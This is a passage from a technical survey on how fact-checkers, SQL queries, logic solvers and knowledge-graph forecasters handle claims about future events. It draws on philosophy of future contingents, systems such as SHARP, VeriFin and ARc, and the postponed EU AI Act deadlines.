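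A programmer can also choose an assumption by accident. If a table has no entry for fiscal 2027, an SQL query that checks whether there is an entry for that year above $70 billion returns "false", and so does one that checks for an entry at or below $70 billion. If a query fetches the value and compares it with $70 billion, the comparison gives "unknown", because SQL treats the missing value as a "null".

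"Unknown" corresponds to the verdict that most checkers call "insufficient" or "not enough information". It is the right verdict for (b), but it covers gaps that have quite different causes:

| Claim, checked in December 2026 | Why there is no entry | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple spent over $1 billion on car research in fiscal 2019 | Apple does not publish research costs by project | Another source, if one exists |
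| Apple's operating expenses will exceed $70 billion in fiscal 2027 | The year has not finished | The accounts for that year |

In the first case the fact exists, and a better search or an inside source might reveal it. In the second, no search can help, because most of the spending hasn't happened. Apple's expenses for fiscal 2026 were between these two cases for some weeks after 26 September 2026, when they were fixed but not yet public.

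A checker could separate these cases by comparing dates. If the period in the claim ends after the date of the check, it could return "not yet" and the date the accounts are due. If the period has ended, it could return "not found". The three-label systems described earlier don't do this, so a person who gets "insufficient" can't tell whether to look elsewhere or wait.

### Whether a prediction is already true or false

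The "not yet" label leaves open whether (b) is already true but unknown, or has no truth value until the money is spent. Philosophers have argued about this for more than two thousand years. They call such claims *future contingents*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* defines as statements about future events that are neither impossible nor inevitable. The main positions differ on the truth value, if any, of a prediction P and of the sentence "P or not P".

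#### Aristotle and the sea battle

Aristotle wrote in *On Interpretation* that "a sea-fight must either take place to-morrow or not", but that neither outcome is necessary. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* reconstructs his argument, if it were already true today that there will be a battle, nobody could prevent it, and if it were already false, the battle would be impossible. Since the battle might or might not happen, the prediction that it will is neither true nor false today.

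*Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* sets out a standard interpretation on which Aristotle still accepted "P or not P". A checker that followed him would return "insufficient" for "there will be a battle" and "supported" for "there will or will not be a battle". It also could not mark both outcomes as false, because Aristotle called it indefensible to say that an event neither will nor will not take place.

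#### Łukasiewicz's third value

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz turned the argument into a formal system in the 1920s. His example, which the Open Logic Project's *Łukasiewicz logic* quotes, is the sentence "I shall be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of next year". He gave such sentences a third value, ½, between 0 for false and 1 for true. The value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts:

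$$v(\text{not }P)=1-v(P),\qquad v(P\text{ or }Q)=\max\bigl(v(P),v(Q)\bigr).$$

If P has the value ½, so do "not P" and "P or not P". A checker built on these rules would return "insufficient" for the claim that Łukasiewicz either will or will not be in Warsaw at that moment. SQL uses the same rules for "or" and "not", so it returns "unknown" for the condition that a missing value either is or is not above $70 billion.

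The logician Arthur Prior objected that no choice of values can fix this if the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. When P is undetermined, "not P" is undetermined too, so "P or not P" must get the same value as "P or P". But "P or P" is equivalent to P and therefore undetermined, while "P or not P" is plainly true.

Checkers that split answers into claims can have the same problem. People reason from the fact that an event either will or won't happen. An admiral might say that the fleet needs fuel if there is a battle and needs fuel to sail home if there isn't, so it needs fuel. The conclusion follows without anyone knowing whether there will be a battle. But if a checker rates each outcome "insufficient" separately and combines the ratings by Łukasiewicz's rules, it can't confirm even that one of the two cases must apply.

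#### Branching time

In a 1958 letter to Prior, Saul Kripke suggested that time could be drawn as a tree. The present is the root, and each path through the branches, which logicians call a *history*, is one complete way events could go. For claim (b), Apple might spend $66 billion in fiscal 2027 in one history, $74 billion in another and $81 billion in a third.

In Prior's preferred system, which he named after the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, "it will happen" is true if it happens in every history, and false otherwise. With the three histories above, "expenses will exceed $70 billion" and "expenses will be $70 billion or less" are both false. Prior thought that nothing can make a statement about a free choice true before the person has chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this system can't express an ordinary forecast, because someone who says it will be sunny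 in London tomorrow means more than "possibly" and less than "necessarily".

A closed-world database also returns "false" for both claims, but simply because it has no entry for fiscal 2027, either above $70 billion or at or below that amount.

Richmond Thomason found a way to keep the tree and also keep "P or not P". Thomason (2007), in *Truth After the Fact in Indeterminist Tense Logic*, restates his theory from 1970, which has two steps. The first step evaluates a sentence in each history separately, where every prediction is simply true or false. The second step calls a sentence true at the present moment $m$ only if it is true in every history $h$ that passes through $m$:

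$$m \models \varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad m,h \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } h \in H_m .$$

Here $\varphi$ is any sentence and $H_m$ is the set of histories through $m$. Philosophers call this method *supervaluation*. Claim (b) is true in two of the three histories and false in the other, so it is neither true nor false now. "P or not P" is true in all three, so it is true now. "Expenses will exceed $60 billion" is also true in all three, so a checker could support it today.

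That last verdict depends on which histories are in the set. Adding one in which Apple sells half its business would change it. A record of Apple's past accounts doesn't list possible futures, so a checker that has only that record can support very little about 2027 beyond what logic and fixed rules guarantee.

If Apple's expenses do exceed $70 billion, it will seem natural in November 2027 to say that the prediction was true all along, even though in 2026 there were still histories in which it was false. Thomason resolves this conflict by assessing a prediction at two moments, the moment of the prediction and a later one up to which events count as settled. A checker can do the same by storing the date of the check with the verdict. "Insufficient as of December 2026" and "supported as of November 2027" can then both be correct verdicts on the same claim.

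Other philosophers keep ordinary logic. *Future Contingency and Classical Indeterminism* describes a view in which every statement is either true or false, although it may be indeterminate which.

| View | Verdict on P | Verdict on "P or not P" |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle, on the standard interpretation | insufficient | supported |
| Łukasiewicz | insufficient | insufficient |
| Prior's Peircean system | refuted | refuted, if "not P" means "expenses will be $70 billion or less" |
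| Thomason | insufficient | supported |
| Classical indeterminism | insufficient | supported |

A designer can choose sensible verdicts without deciding which metaphysical view is right. Three of the five views lead, for different reasons, to "insufficient" for the prediction P and "supported" for "P or not P". The other two lead to verdicts that would mislead a user. To return the sensible verdicts, the checker has to evaluate "P or not P" as a whole, which a solver can do without any data about 2027.

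### Schedules, projections and targets

Some records contain future dates. Wikidata gives the 2028 Summer Olympics in Los Angeles a start time of 14 July 2028, using the same "start time" property it uses for past events. A checker that looked up "The Los Angeles Olympics will open on 14 July 2028" would find a matching entry and could return "supported".

A scheduled date can change after a database records it. Until 24 March 2020, any up-to-date sports database would have listed 24 July 2020 as the opening date of the Tokyo Olympics. The organisers then postponed the Games because of the pandemic, and they opened on 23 July 2021. A checker that had supported "The Olympics will open in Tokyo on 24 July 2020" in February would have passed a false prediction, even though the database entry was an accurate record of the organisers' plan at the time.

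*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) trains models to reason as if they were at an earlier date, and uses a second model to criticise their answers. The second model may accept a statement that an event was scheduled, planned or expected if people could have known this before the cutoff date, but it must reject a statement that the event had already happened. This rule does not cover "the Games will open on 24 July", which reports neither a plan nor a completed event. A checker could rewrite that claim as "the organisers have scheduled the Games to open on 24 July" and return "supported" only for the rewritten version.

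Looking up a future date works only if the record shows which entries are plans. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, built a dataset that links time series of prices and search trends to news events. They record the date an event was announced separately from the date it occurs, and they mark events as scheduled or predictive. With those fields, a checker could tell that an entry dated next July comes from an announcement made this March.

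Official projections are harder to recognise because they often continue a series of past measurements. In 2019, the United Nations projected that India's population would overtake China's around 2027. Its 2022 projections changed the year to 2023, and the UN later put the date in April 2023. A checker using the 2019 figures would have supported the claim that China would still have more people than India in 2025. The 2025 figures were in the same table and units as the 2015 figures, and only the date showed that they were projections.

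The verdict on a projection should therefore include who made it and when. The statement "The UN projected in 2019 that India would overtake China around 2027" was true when the UN published the figures and remains true after a later edition replaces the projection, as long as the record keeps the old edition and its transaction time.

Targets are the weakest evidence of what will happen. The United Kingdom has a legal target of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and a graph could store this as a triple with the date 2050. The triple would support the claim "the UK has a target of net zero by 2050", but governments miss targets too often for it to be evidence that emissions will reach net zero by then.

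Schedules and projections are still useful evidence. Apart from the Tokyo postponement, only the world wars have stopped a Summer Olympics from taking place in its planned year, so the Los Angeles schedule makes a 2028 opening very likely. But an estimate based on that history is a forecast, and a lookup can't check it. Programs can also generate future quadruples, as *Beyond Known Facts* does to create test data. Unless these guesses are labeled, they look exactly like stored facts.

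### Recent checkers and their test data

Several recent checkers take dates into account. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) describes some of them, including ChronoFact, which builds timelines from the events in a claim and in the evidence. Three other projects from 2025 and 2026 give enough detail to work out how they would handle a prediction.

#### TSVer: claims checked against time series

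*TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) contains 304 claims from 41 fact-checking organisations and 400 time series from Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on subjects such as health, population and emissions. To check a claim, a model first chooses the relevant series from their titles and descriptions. It then selects countries and years, reads the figures, and gives one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence, which includes cherry-picking.

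Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with the right verdict on 63.57% of the claims, and GPT-5.2 reached 62.86%. These scores are modest, because a program that always answered "refuted" would be right on about 54% of the claims in the dataset. Current models would probably do better. Much of the difficulty was in finding the right data. Gemini scored only 27.87 out of 100 for choosing the right series and years.

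The choice of years can change a verdict even for claims about the past. In 2021, Boris Johnson made a claim about British emissions and economic growth since 1990. Gemini used the figures for 1990 to 2019 and found that they supported him. The human annotators used the figures up to 2020, which included the effects of the pandemic, and the original fact-check said that Johnson had relied on outdated numbers. The 2019 entries were correct, but later figures had superseded them by the time he spoke.

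Strong and Vlachos call their evidence "historical" and don't report how many claims concern a date later than the claim itself. Their filter kept claims that contained numbers and expressions of time, so a sentence about 2030 could have passed it. The dataset might also include old predictions whose dates have passed, such as a 2015 claim about 2019. Testing a checker on those would be useful, but would only show how well it handles predictions once the data exists. Our World in Data also publishes UN population projections up to 2100, so a checker that uses more of the site would have to distinguish projections from measurements.

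#### SHARP: triples checked with a graph and the web

In SHARP, a program by Ma and colleagues, a language model plans how to check a triple and then chooses among five tools. Three search the graph for definitions, neighbouring facts and paths between two entities, and the other two search Wikipedia and the web. After each result, the model chooses what to look up next, for up to ten turns.

Ma and colleagues tested SHARP on triples from two existing collections, one drawn from Wikidata and the other from Freebase, an older graph. Each test set had 500 stored triples and 500 false ones, which they made by replacing one entity with another of the same type. SHARP correctly judged 93.6% of the Wikidata triples and 87.1% of the Freebase triples. Without Wikipedia and the web, it judged only 80.5% and 75.7% correctly, so a good part of its accuracy came from ordinary text.

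Ma and colleagues removed the triple in question from the graph search results, so the test resembles a lookup with a missing entry. SHARP had to work out the answer from related facts and text. This is reasonable for a birthplace, which is usually recorded somewhere on the web, but related facts and web pages can only support a guess about Apple's expenses in fiscal 2027.

SHARP would make that guess. If it hasn't reached a verdict after ten turns, its instructions require it to choose the more probable one, and the test counts any refusal as an error. Ma and colleagues use this rule only for testing and recommend that a deployed system abstain when the evidence is insufficient. But a designer who chose the version with the highest test score would get one that never abstains. Ma and colleagues also examined the evidence SHARP gave for 100 correct verdicts and found that it supported only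 84 of them. A supervisor could not have confirmed the other 16 from that evidence.

The test sets almost certainly contain very few claims about the future. Every true triple was already in a graph, so a future event could appear only if somebody had stored it as a schedule or plan. The false triples are altered copies of stored ones.

#### DeLIVeR: questions put to a graph

*DeLIVeR* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to turn a claim into several questions, for example about who was involved, when something happened and whether anything contradicts the claim. The program then retrieves the knowledge graph entries most similar to each question. A second language model reads these entries and answers "true", "false" or "not enough information".

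DeLIVeR's best F1 scores were 83.73 on LIAR, 84.57 on FEVER and 79.70 on PolitiFact. Wrong detections and missed ones both lower F1, which runs from 0 to 100. LIAR and PolitiFact contain political statements. The strongest competing method, HippoRAG2, scored about ten points lower on each dataset.

The search would cause trouble with predictions because it always returns the most similar entry, whereas the SQL query came back empty. For (b) it would probably return Apple's expenses for some earlier year, and the second model would have to detect that the year was wrong. Also, only 58.7% of the graph's connections have a date.

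Second, the search favours entries dated close to the claim's publication. This helps with a politician's statement about current unemployment. But if somebody predicts in December 2026 what Apple will spend in fiscal 2027, the search favours entries from around December 2026, even when it is run in 2028 and the graph might contain the right figure. Nguyen and colleagues examined 200 of DeLIVeR's wrong verdicts on PolitiFact and found that 48% involved evidence that didn't match the question well, a problem they link especially to nuanced and time-sensitive claims.

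Their test data doesn't separate claims about the future from other claims. Ghafouri and colleagues found hardly any in FEVER. LIAR and PolitiFact may contain more, since politicians make plenty of predictions, but the paper gives no count. Its counts of real and fake items add up to the total for each collection, with 3,333 of each for FEVER, so "not enough information" appears never to be the right answer in these tests. Yet it is the only correct answer a lookup could give to (b) before Apple publishes its accounts for 2027.

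## Deriving verdicts with rules and solvers

A lookup returns only stored facts, but a solver can also derive facts that aren't stored, for example by adding two of Apple's filed costs to get a total. Claim (b), that Apple's operating expenses will exceed $70 billion in fiscal 2027, has no entry to look up. It also can't be settled indirectly from existing entries and rules, although a few kinds of prediction can.

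### Turning sentences into constraints

Solvers work on formulas, so a language model first translates the rules and the claim into logic. Amazon sells a checker called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) that does this for company policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and An, Bayless and colleagues report tests of the finished product in a later version.

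In their example, a park's price list says admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. The model first defines variables, such as one for whether it is the low season and one for the admission fee, and describes each in English. It then uses those variables to write the rules, such as "if it is the low season, the admission fee equals 0.75 times the base fee." The model translates the claim with the same variables, so the solver can combine it with the rules.

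ARc divides each claim into premises, which describe the case, and a conclusion. In "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the first clause is the premise and the second is the conclusion.

### Follows, contradicted or undetermined

Let R be the rules together with the known facts, and let c be the claim. The solver runs two tests, which give three possible results:

- If R and not-c cannot both hold, c *follows* from R. Logicians also say that R *entails* c.
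- If R and c cannot both hold, R *contradicts* c.
- If R is compatible with c and also with not-c, the claim is *undetermined*.

A checker needs to test both whether c is compatible with R and whether c follows from R. With only the first test, it would pass every undetermined claim, and with only the second, it could not tell an undetermined claim from a false one. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two tests to a language model's own knowledge by asking the model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. In the paper's example, the model could do neither for the discovery of America in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it.

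A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit to the park, and a chatbot says no. The park's price list leaves the answer undetermined. Without credits, the visit costs $35.75 after the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. But the park also sells credits for 60 cents that each count as a dollar towards admission. Using them reduces the discount to 25%, yet a senior who uses 15 credits pays about $35.34 in all. The solver returned one case in which the visitor gets in and one in which the visitor doesn't. Two Claude models had missed this and judged the chatbot's answer correct.

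Most predictions are in the same position, except that the missing fact is an event that hasn't happened yet. The table applies the two tests to four predictions about Apple's fiscal 2027, using only the rule that operating expenses equal research costs plus selling and administrative costs.

| Prediction for fiscal 2027 | Can R and not-c both hold? | Can R and c both hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
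| If research costs exceed $45 billion and selling and administration exceeds $27 billion, operating expenses will exceed $70 billion | no | yes | follows |
| Research will cost $50 billion, selling and administration $28 billion, and operating expenses will be $70 billion | yes | no | contradicted |
| Operating expenses will exceed $70 billion | yes | yes | undetermined |
| Operating expenses will exceed $700 billion | yes | yes | undetermined |

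The first prediction follows because 45 and 27 add up to 72, but it leaves open whether Apple will spend that much. The last two get the same result, although one is likely and the other absurd. Rules of this kind relate quantities to each other without limiting their size, so they allow almost any total for 2027. The test resembles Thomason's, in which a prediction is true now only if it is true in every possible history. Here the solver checks every set of values that the rules allow, and people seldom predict something that holds in all of them.

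### How VeriFin reaches a verdict

VeriFin, the checker for company accounts, limits the errors the language model can make in translation. The model proposes a plan for answering the question, naming the measure, period, unit, required figures and formula. VeriFin checks this plan against the company's filings before the solver runs. Claim (a), about Apple's operating expenses in fiscal 2025, would go through three steps.

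First, VeriFin links each figure in the plan to a filed fact with the right concept, period and unit. It uses the filed value even if the model extracted a different number.

Second, it fixes the formula without reference to the answer, because a model that chose its own formula could choose one that produces its own answer. The formula can come from the question, from the company's own rules for adding up its accounts, from a list of standard financial measures, or from a definition in the filing. If none of these sources gives a complete and unambiguous formula, VeriFin abstains.

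Third, the solver checks whether all the constraints can hold together. In millions of dollars, they are

$$(x_1=34{,}550)\ \wedge\ (x_2=27{,}601)\ \wedge\ (\hat v=x_1+x_2)\ \wedge\ (|\hat v-v_c|\le 0.5),$$

where $v_c$ is the model's answer and the 0.5 allows for rounding to the nearest million. If the constraints can all hold, the verdict is "Verified". Otherwise it is "Violated", and the solver can list the constraints that conflict.

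With this procedure, VeriFin accepted none of Qwen3-30B's wrong answers to the 600 questions described earlier, but it rejected 63 correct answers. The questions suited VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built them from the same company-declared sums that it uses as formulas. VeriFin's coverage was at least 97% for each of the six models that wrote answers.

On 67 questions from FinanceBench, an existing question set about company filings, VeriFin's coverage ranged from 49% to 82%, depending on which model wrote the answers. Coverage could be lower on unfamiliar questions, since 19 of the 59 measures in VeriFin's list are specific to FinanceBench. VeriFin had no false accepts on these 67 questions either, but for two of the models it accepted only ten answers each. With ten correct answers out of ten, the paper's 95% confidence interval for precision extends down to 69%.

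#### Claim (b) with the figures left open

VeriFin checks answers that are single numbers, so (b) would need an inequality as its last constraint, which is easy to add. Even with that change, (b) fails at the first step because Apple's filings contain the right concepts in the right unit but no facts for fiscal 2027. Under Hall and colleagues' rules, a figure without a fact for the required period stays unbound, and one unbound figure stops the check. VeriFin must therefore abstain, and it reports which requirement it could not establish.

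Suppose a programmer removed this rule and let the solver run with the 2027 figures left open. The constraints for (b) would be

$$(\hat v=x_1+x_2)\ \wedge\ (\hat v>70{,}000).$$

The solver could now assign any values to $x_1$ and $x_2$. Values of 45,000 and 26,000 satisfy the constraints, so the verdict would be "Verified". But the opposite claim would also pass with values of 30,000 and 20,000, and a claim that expenses will exceed $700 billion would pass with 400,000 and 350,000.

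For claim (a), a checker can safely treat "the constraints can all hold" as "the claim is correct". The filed figures leave only one possible total, so any answer compatible with them also follows from them, within rounding. When a figure is unknown, a claim can be compatible with the constraints without following from them, so the checker has to test not-c as well.

### Wrong translations and missing facts

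A checker may return "undetermined" because the record lacks a fact or because the model translated something badly. Better translation can fix only the second problem.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, look for bad translations by comparing repeated translations of the same text. In their system, VERIMED, a language model translated each of 64 safety requirements for kidney dialysis machines into logic five times, and a solver checked whether the five versions meant the same. For 12 requirements they didn't. Two of the requirements set flow limits of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, and the translations disagreed about a flow of exactly 200. The solver returned such cases as examples, the model reworded the requirements, and the translations then agreed for all 64.

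Translations can agree and still be wrong, and a solver may not detect the error. Hall and Eiers altered each requirement in turn. One requires the machine to disconnect and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C, and its altered version requires the opposite. All 64 altered sets of requirements remained free of contradictions. VERIMED detected 63 of the changes, but only because it could compare each altered requirement with the original.

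A solver's verdict can also hide a mistake in the translation. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared 950 translations written by language models with reference versions. In 260 of them, the solver returned the same verdict as for the reference, although the formulas meant different things. A typical error is to write "less than" for "more than".

This kind of error is especially hard to notice in a prediction. If the translator reversed (b), the solver would test whether Apple's expenses will be *below* $70 billion, and the result would again be "undetermined", so nobody would notice the error in 2026. But if the checker stored the reversed formula and tested it against the fiscal 2027 accounts, it would return the wrong verdict.

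One way to look for such errors is to translate the formula back into English, translate that into logic again, and compare the two formulas. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tested this on two Texas legal codes in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. However, this check can miss a reversed comparison, which may come back unchanged. In Singh and colleagues' tests, a check of this type ranked a faithful translation above an unfaithful one only about 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A model they trained to spot unfaithful translations did so about 96% of the time.

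#### The cost of demanding agreement

ARc uses three language models to translate each claim and, by default, gives a verdict only if all three translations agree. An and colleagues tested it three times on each of 563 answers about policy documents. With a single translation, ARc approved a wrong answer in 27 of the 1,689 decisions. Requiring three translations to agree reduced this to 10, but it also reduced the share of correct answers approved from 28% to 15%.

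Amazon's headline result for this test is a "soundness" of 99.4%, which is 100% minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. A checker that never approved anything would therefore score 100%. ARc approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report the share of correct answers that were approved.

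Choosing the most common translation is also risky. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) discusses the rule that all requests to a payment service must be "authenticated". This could mean that each request needs some valid credential, or that it needs a particular, much stricter kind. A translation that is too weak lets violations through, and one that is too strong rejects requests that should pass. The most common translation was unsafe in a quarter of the 20 cases that experts judged. Acar and Goldweber's method orders the candidate translations from strictest to loosest and relaxes the rule one step at a time. It was safe in all 20 cases, though they found at least three unsafe results among 152 further statements.

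Much ordinary text never becomes a formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, which checks machine-written reports on damaged medical devices. It uses fixed patterns to compare dates, serial numbers and other structured details with the source material, and compares free text by similarity of meaning. In 100 test runs for each component, it detected 83% of invented structured details and 72% of invented statements. Free text is harder to check because an invented sentence can be worded much like a true one. A forecast, for example that a pump will fail within two years, would match nothing in the source, so HAIMEDA would probably flag it as an invention.

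#### Repairing an answer that cannot yet be right

Even if all three of ARc's models translated (b) correctly and agreed, the result would stay "undetermined" until Apple published its accounts.

The difference matters when a checker sends its results back to the model for revision. Hall and Eiers asked a model 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation. After up to five retries without feedback, the solver accepted 55.4% of the answers. With a list of the requirements each answer had violated, it accepted 80%. When the model also received a concrete situation in which its answer violated the requirements, the figure rose to 98.5%. This works because the requirements already determine the right answer, and the solver's example identifies what the model's answer missed.

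For (b), the solver's example would be a possible fiscal 2027 in which Apple spends $60 billion. This doesn't reveal an error for the model to correct. The model could still get the claim approved by adding conditions until it follows from the rules, as the first prediction in the table does. ARc's feedback encourages this kind of revision because it shows which extra premises would make an undetermined conclusion valid. That is useful for the park visitor, who needs to know about the credits, but someone who asked for a forecast would get a conditional statement that is true by addition and doesn't predict what Apple will spend.

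Formulas can also lose the order of events. VERIMED describes the state of a machine at one moment, so it can only approximate a requirement that the pump "stops and remains stopped". An and colleagues list unstated time limits as one cause of ARc's wrong translations. Translating a prediction into a formula can therefore drop its date, just as splitting it can.

### Dates fixed by law

Laws and contracts contain rules about particular future dates, and a solver can derive predictions from these rules. American law puts presidential elections on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November of every fourth year. A solver with a calendar can work out that the next one is on 7 November 2028, even if no database lists it.

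The European Union's AI Act shows how such a derivation can fail. Under the text adopted in June 2024, the requirements for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would apply from 2 August 2026. A translator could encode this as a rule that the requirements apply on every day from 2 August 2026 onwards. Suppose that in May 2025 a model's answer to a software company stated that the company would have to meet them on 1 September 2026. The rule contradicts the negation of this claim, so the checker would have returned "supported" with a one-line proof.

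The claim turned out to be false because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July that amends the Act, postponed the requirements. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the requirements were due to apply. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, they now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028.

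Neither the translation nor the solver had made a mistake. The derivation was *valid*, which means that the conclusion had to be true if the premises were. But one of the premises was an accurate account of the law in May 2025 and no longer accurate in September 2026. The rule had left out a condition that any lawyer would take for granted, "unless amended". Written out, it is

$$(\text{the 2024 text is still in force on } d)\ \wedge\ (d\ge \text{2 August 2026})\ \rightarrow\ \text{the requirements apply on } d.$$

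In May 2025, the record could confirm that the 2024 text was in force that month, but not that it would be in force in September 2026. Tim Cook's open-ended term as chief executive poses the same problem. If the rule includes the condition that the EU does not amend the Act, the solver returns "undetermined" for the claim that the requirements will apply on 1 September 2026. It can still derive the claim "unless the EU amends the Act, the requirements will apply on 1 September 2026".

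Even if the Act is not amended, its rules can only show what the law will require, so they can't be used to derive whether companies will meet those requirements by a certain date.

### Rules that allow exceptions

The conclusion of a *defeasible rule* holds by default, and the checker withdraws that conclusion if it finds an exception. This lets the checker support a plain statement about a future legal date, such as the date of the next presidential election. A checker that required "unless amended" every time could never support such a statement.

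Legal texts and company policies often state a general rule and then list exceptions. The airline refund policy in An and colleagues' case study first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. Later it lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. ARc had translated both parts as strict rules. When it checked a correct answer, that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, one rule forbade the refund and the other granted it, so ARc labelled the situation "Impossible". After people had spent several hours revising the rules, ARc approved 45% of the correct answers in a small test, up from 25%, and none of the wrong ones. Catala, a programming language for writing statutes as code, avoids this problem by letting the programmer state a general rule and attach exceptions to it.

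Ordinary logic has no such mechanism, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If a programmer added the Digital Omnibus to the old rules, the combined rules would imply both that the requirements apply on 1 September 2026 and that they don't. Neither a claim nor its opposite is compatible with contradictory rules, so the solver would find that every claim both follows from the rules and is contradicted by them. Allen and colleagues use a logic that keeps contradictions from spreading, and with it they found 92 contradictions in a collection of statements about medicines while the rest stayed usable. A company with a compliance deadline also needs to know which rule prevails, and lawyers have the principle that a later law overrides an earlier one.

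Raymond Reiter, who named the closed-world assumption, published a formal system for such reasoning in 1980, called *default logic*. In his notation, the rule for the AI Act would be

$$\frac{\text{the Act sets date } d\ :\ \text{no amendment changes } d}{\text{the requirements apply from } d}.$$

The part before the colon must be known, while the part after it only has to be compatible with everything known so far. In May 2025, the checker would have no record of an amendment, so it would conclude that the requirements apply from 2 August 2026. From 27 July 2026, the default would no longer hold for the August date, so the checker would withdraw that conclusion. A programmer could update the rules using Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with deletions and additions marked. The checker would then derive 2 December 2027,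 again by default.

Defaults work better for the airline's policy than for the Act. The airline's exceptions were already in the document, so a careful translation can include them all. The Digital Omnibus did not exist in May 2025, so nobody could have included it then. The default rule assumes that an amendment not yet enacted will not happen, which applies the closed-world assumption to future legislation. The rule lets a checker correct its verdict without contradicting itself, but the software company would still have received the wrong date in 2025. From a label such as "follows from the law in force in May 2025, unless amended", the company would at least have known what the verdict depended on.

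The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states' ministers adopted it in June 2026. In the meantime, a checker that recorded only the law in force would have kept deriving the old date, while people who followed the negotiations had good reason to expect a new one. A programmer could make the checker suspend a default whenever somebody proposes an amendment, but many proposals fail, so it would abstain on dates that never change.

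There were also no earlier amendments to suggest that the Act might change. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that these were the first since its adoption. The American rule that puts the election on a Tuesday in November dates from 1845. A solver that applied both rules in May 2025 would have returned "follows" for both the 2028 election and the August 2026 deadline.

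## Predicting future facts from a knowledge graph

The solver in the last section could not rule out $700 billion of operating expenses for Apple in fiscal 2027. People dismiss that figure because they know what Apple has spent before, and a program can also learn from past data. In *temporal knowledge graph forecasting*, a program receives a graph's dated triples up to some time $t$ and an incomplete triple for a later time, such as (Angela Merkel, consult, ?, 9 August 2014). It then ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer. When a lookup finds nothing, a checker could compare a model's prediction with this ranking.

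Researchers often test these programs on ICEWS and GDELT, two collections of political events that software extracts from news reports. Two other common test sets, WIKI and YAGO, contain longer-lasting facts, such as which club a footballer plays for.

### Learning a rule from past events

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *TLogic*, use the question about Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, to show how a program can learn rules from a graph. One of its rules is that if one person discusses something with another by telephone, the first will later consult the second:

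$$(E_1,\text{consult},E_2,T_2)\ \leftarrow\ (E_1,\text{discuss by telephone},E_2,T_1),\qquad T_1<T_2.$$

To find such a rule, TLogic picks a past consultation at random and looks for earlier events that connect the same two people. It then replaces the names and dates with variables. A rule's condition can contain up to three earlier events.

Next, TLogic estimates the rule's *confidence*. It samples cases in which the condition held and counts how often the conclusion followed:

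$$\text{confidence}=\frac{\text{sampled calls that a consultation followed}}{\text{all sampled calls}}.$$

The telephone rule has a confidence of 0.57. Merkel spoke to Barack Obama by telephone on 22 July 2014, so the rule makes Obama a candidate for 9 August. His score is a weighted average of the rule's confidence and a term that shrinks as more time passes after the call.

If several rules lead to the same candidate, TLogic combines their scores $s_i$ using *noisy-OR*, $1-\prod_i(1-s_i)$. Another rule, with a confidence of 0.50, also led to Obama, the right answer. Without the time term, the combined score would be $1-0.43\times0.50\approx0.79$.

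The score of 0.79 is not the probability that Merkel would consult Obama on 9 August. Noisy-OR treats the rules as independent evidence, but both rely on contacts between the same two leaders in the same few months. The confidence also has no deadline, because a call counts as a success if a consultation follows on any later date in the data. Finally, the question assumes that Merkel consulted somebody that day. Researchers make these test questions by hiding one entity in an event that did happen, so the program has to work out who was involved without having to predict whether the event would happen.

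### Measuring how good a ranking is

The usual measure is the *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR). For $N$ questions, with the right answer to question $i$ at rank $r_i$,

$$\text{MRR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{r_i}.$$

Suppose a program ranks the right answers to three questions first, second and tenth. Its MRR is $(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac1{10})/3\approx0.53$. A second measure, *Hits@k*, is the share of questions for which the program ranks the right answer in the top $k$. Here Hits@1 is 1/3, Hits@3 is 2/3 and Hits@10 is 1. Papers often multiply both measures by 100.

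Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *History Repeats Itself* with the Brazilian footballer Marta, who played for four clubs between 2001 and 2009. One way to predict her club in 2010 is to score each former club by how recently she played there. With one formula, Los Angeles Sol, her club in 2009, gets 0.9 and the club before it gets 0.8. With another formula they discuss, the same clubs get 0.5 and 0.25. Both formulas give the same order and therefore the same MRR, although 0.9 and 0.5 would be very different probabilities.

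Both formulas would have ranked the wrong club first. Los Angeles Sol folded in January 2010, and Marta spent that season at FC Gold Pride, a club she had not played for before.

### Comparing learned methods with repetition

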